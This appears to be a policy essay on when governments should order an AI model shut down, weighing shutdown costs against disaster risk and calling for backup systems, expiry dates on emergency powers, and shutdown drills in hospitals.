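If shutting down an AI model costs *C* and would certainly prevent a disaster that costs *L*, the shutdown is worth ordering when the chance of the disaster is greater than *C* ÷ *L*. Suppose the disaster would cost $100 billion. If hospitals and banks have no substitute for the model and a shutdown costs $10 billion, officials should wait until the chance of disaster is above 10 per cent. If backups cut the cost of a shutdown to $1 billion, officials can act once the chance is above 1 per cent, which may be days earlier.

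Governments therefore need both resilience and emergency powers, because a government that invests only in the powers may not dare to use them. If the estimates of deaths from higher electricity prices are roughly right, Japan's long nuclear shutdown shows that closing a technology people depend on can kill more of them than the accident that prompted the closure. The nuclear case is not a direct test, since power plants are harder to replace than software, but it is better evidence than any in the AI proposals.

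Cheaper shutdowns also have drawbacks. An official who orders one whenever the chance of disaster reaches 1 per cent will usually be acting on a false alarm, and a leader could more easily use a shutdown to punish a company. The easier the power is to use, the more it needs expiry dates and outside review.

The bills already provide for some preparation. The Kill Switch Act would have the department consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules. But the duties apply to developers, so a hospital or bank that uses the model would have to pay for its own substitute and practise switching to it. If most of them leave this to someone else, many will have no alternative when the first real order is issued.

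Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, argued in March 2026 for preparing before an AI crisis starts. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, from August, offers a method. Capability-based planning starts from abilities that would help in many crises, whereas planners usually imagine a few scenarios and write a plan for each, as Britain did for influenza. For AI, these abilities might include reaching every major developer at night, testing a warning within hours, and running a hospital for a week without its usual AI models. The last would be as useful after a cyberattack or a developer's bankruptcy as after a government order.

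No AI crisis has tested this method either, but governments could try parts of it now. They could switch off a model in one hospital for a day, with staff ready to switch it back on, and count what went wrong. A few dozen such drills would give officials a much better estimate of *C*.
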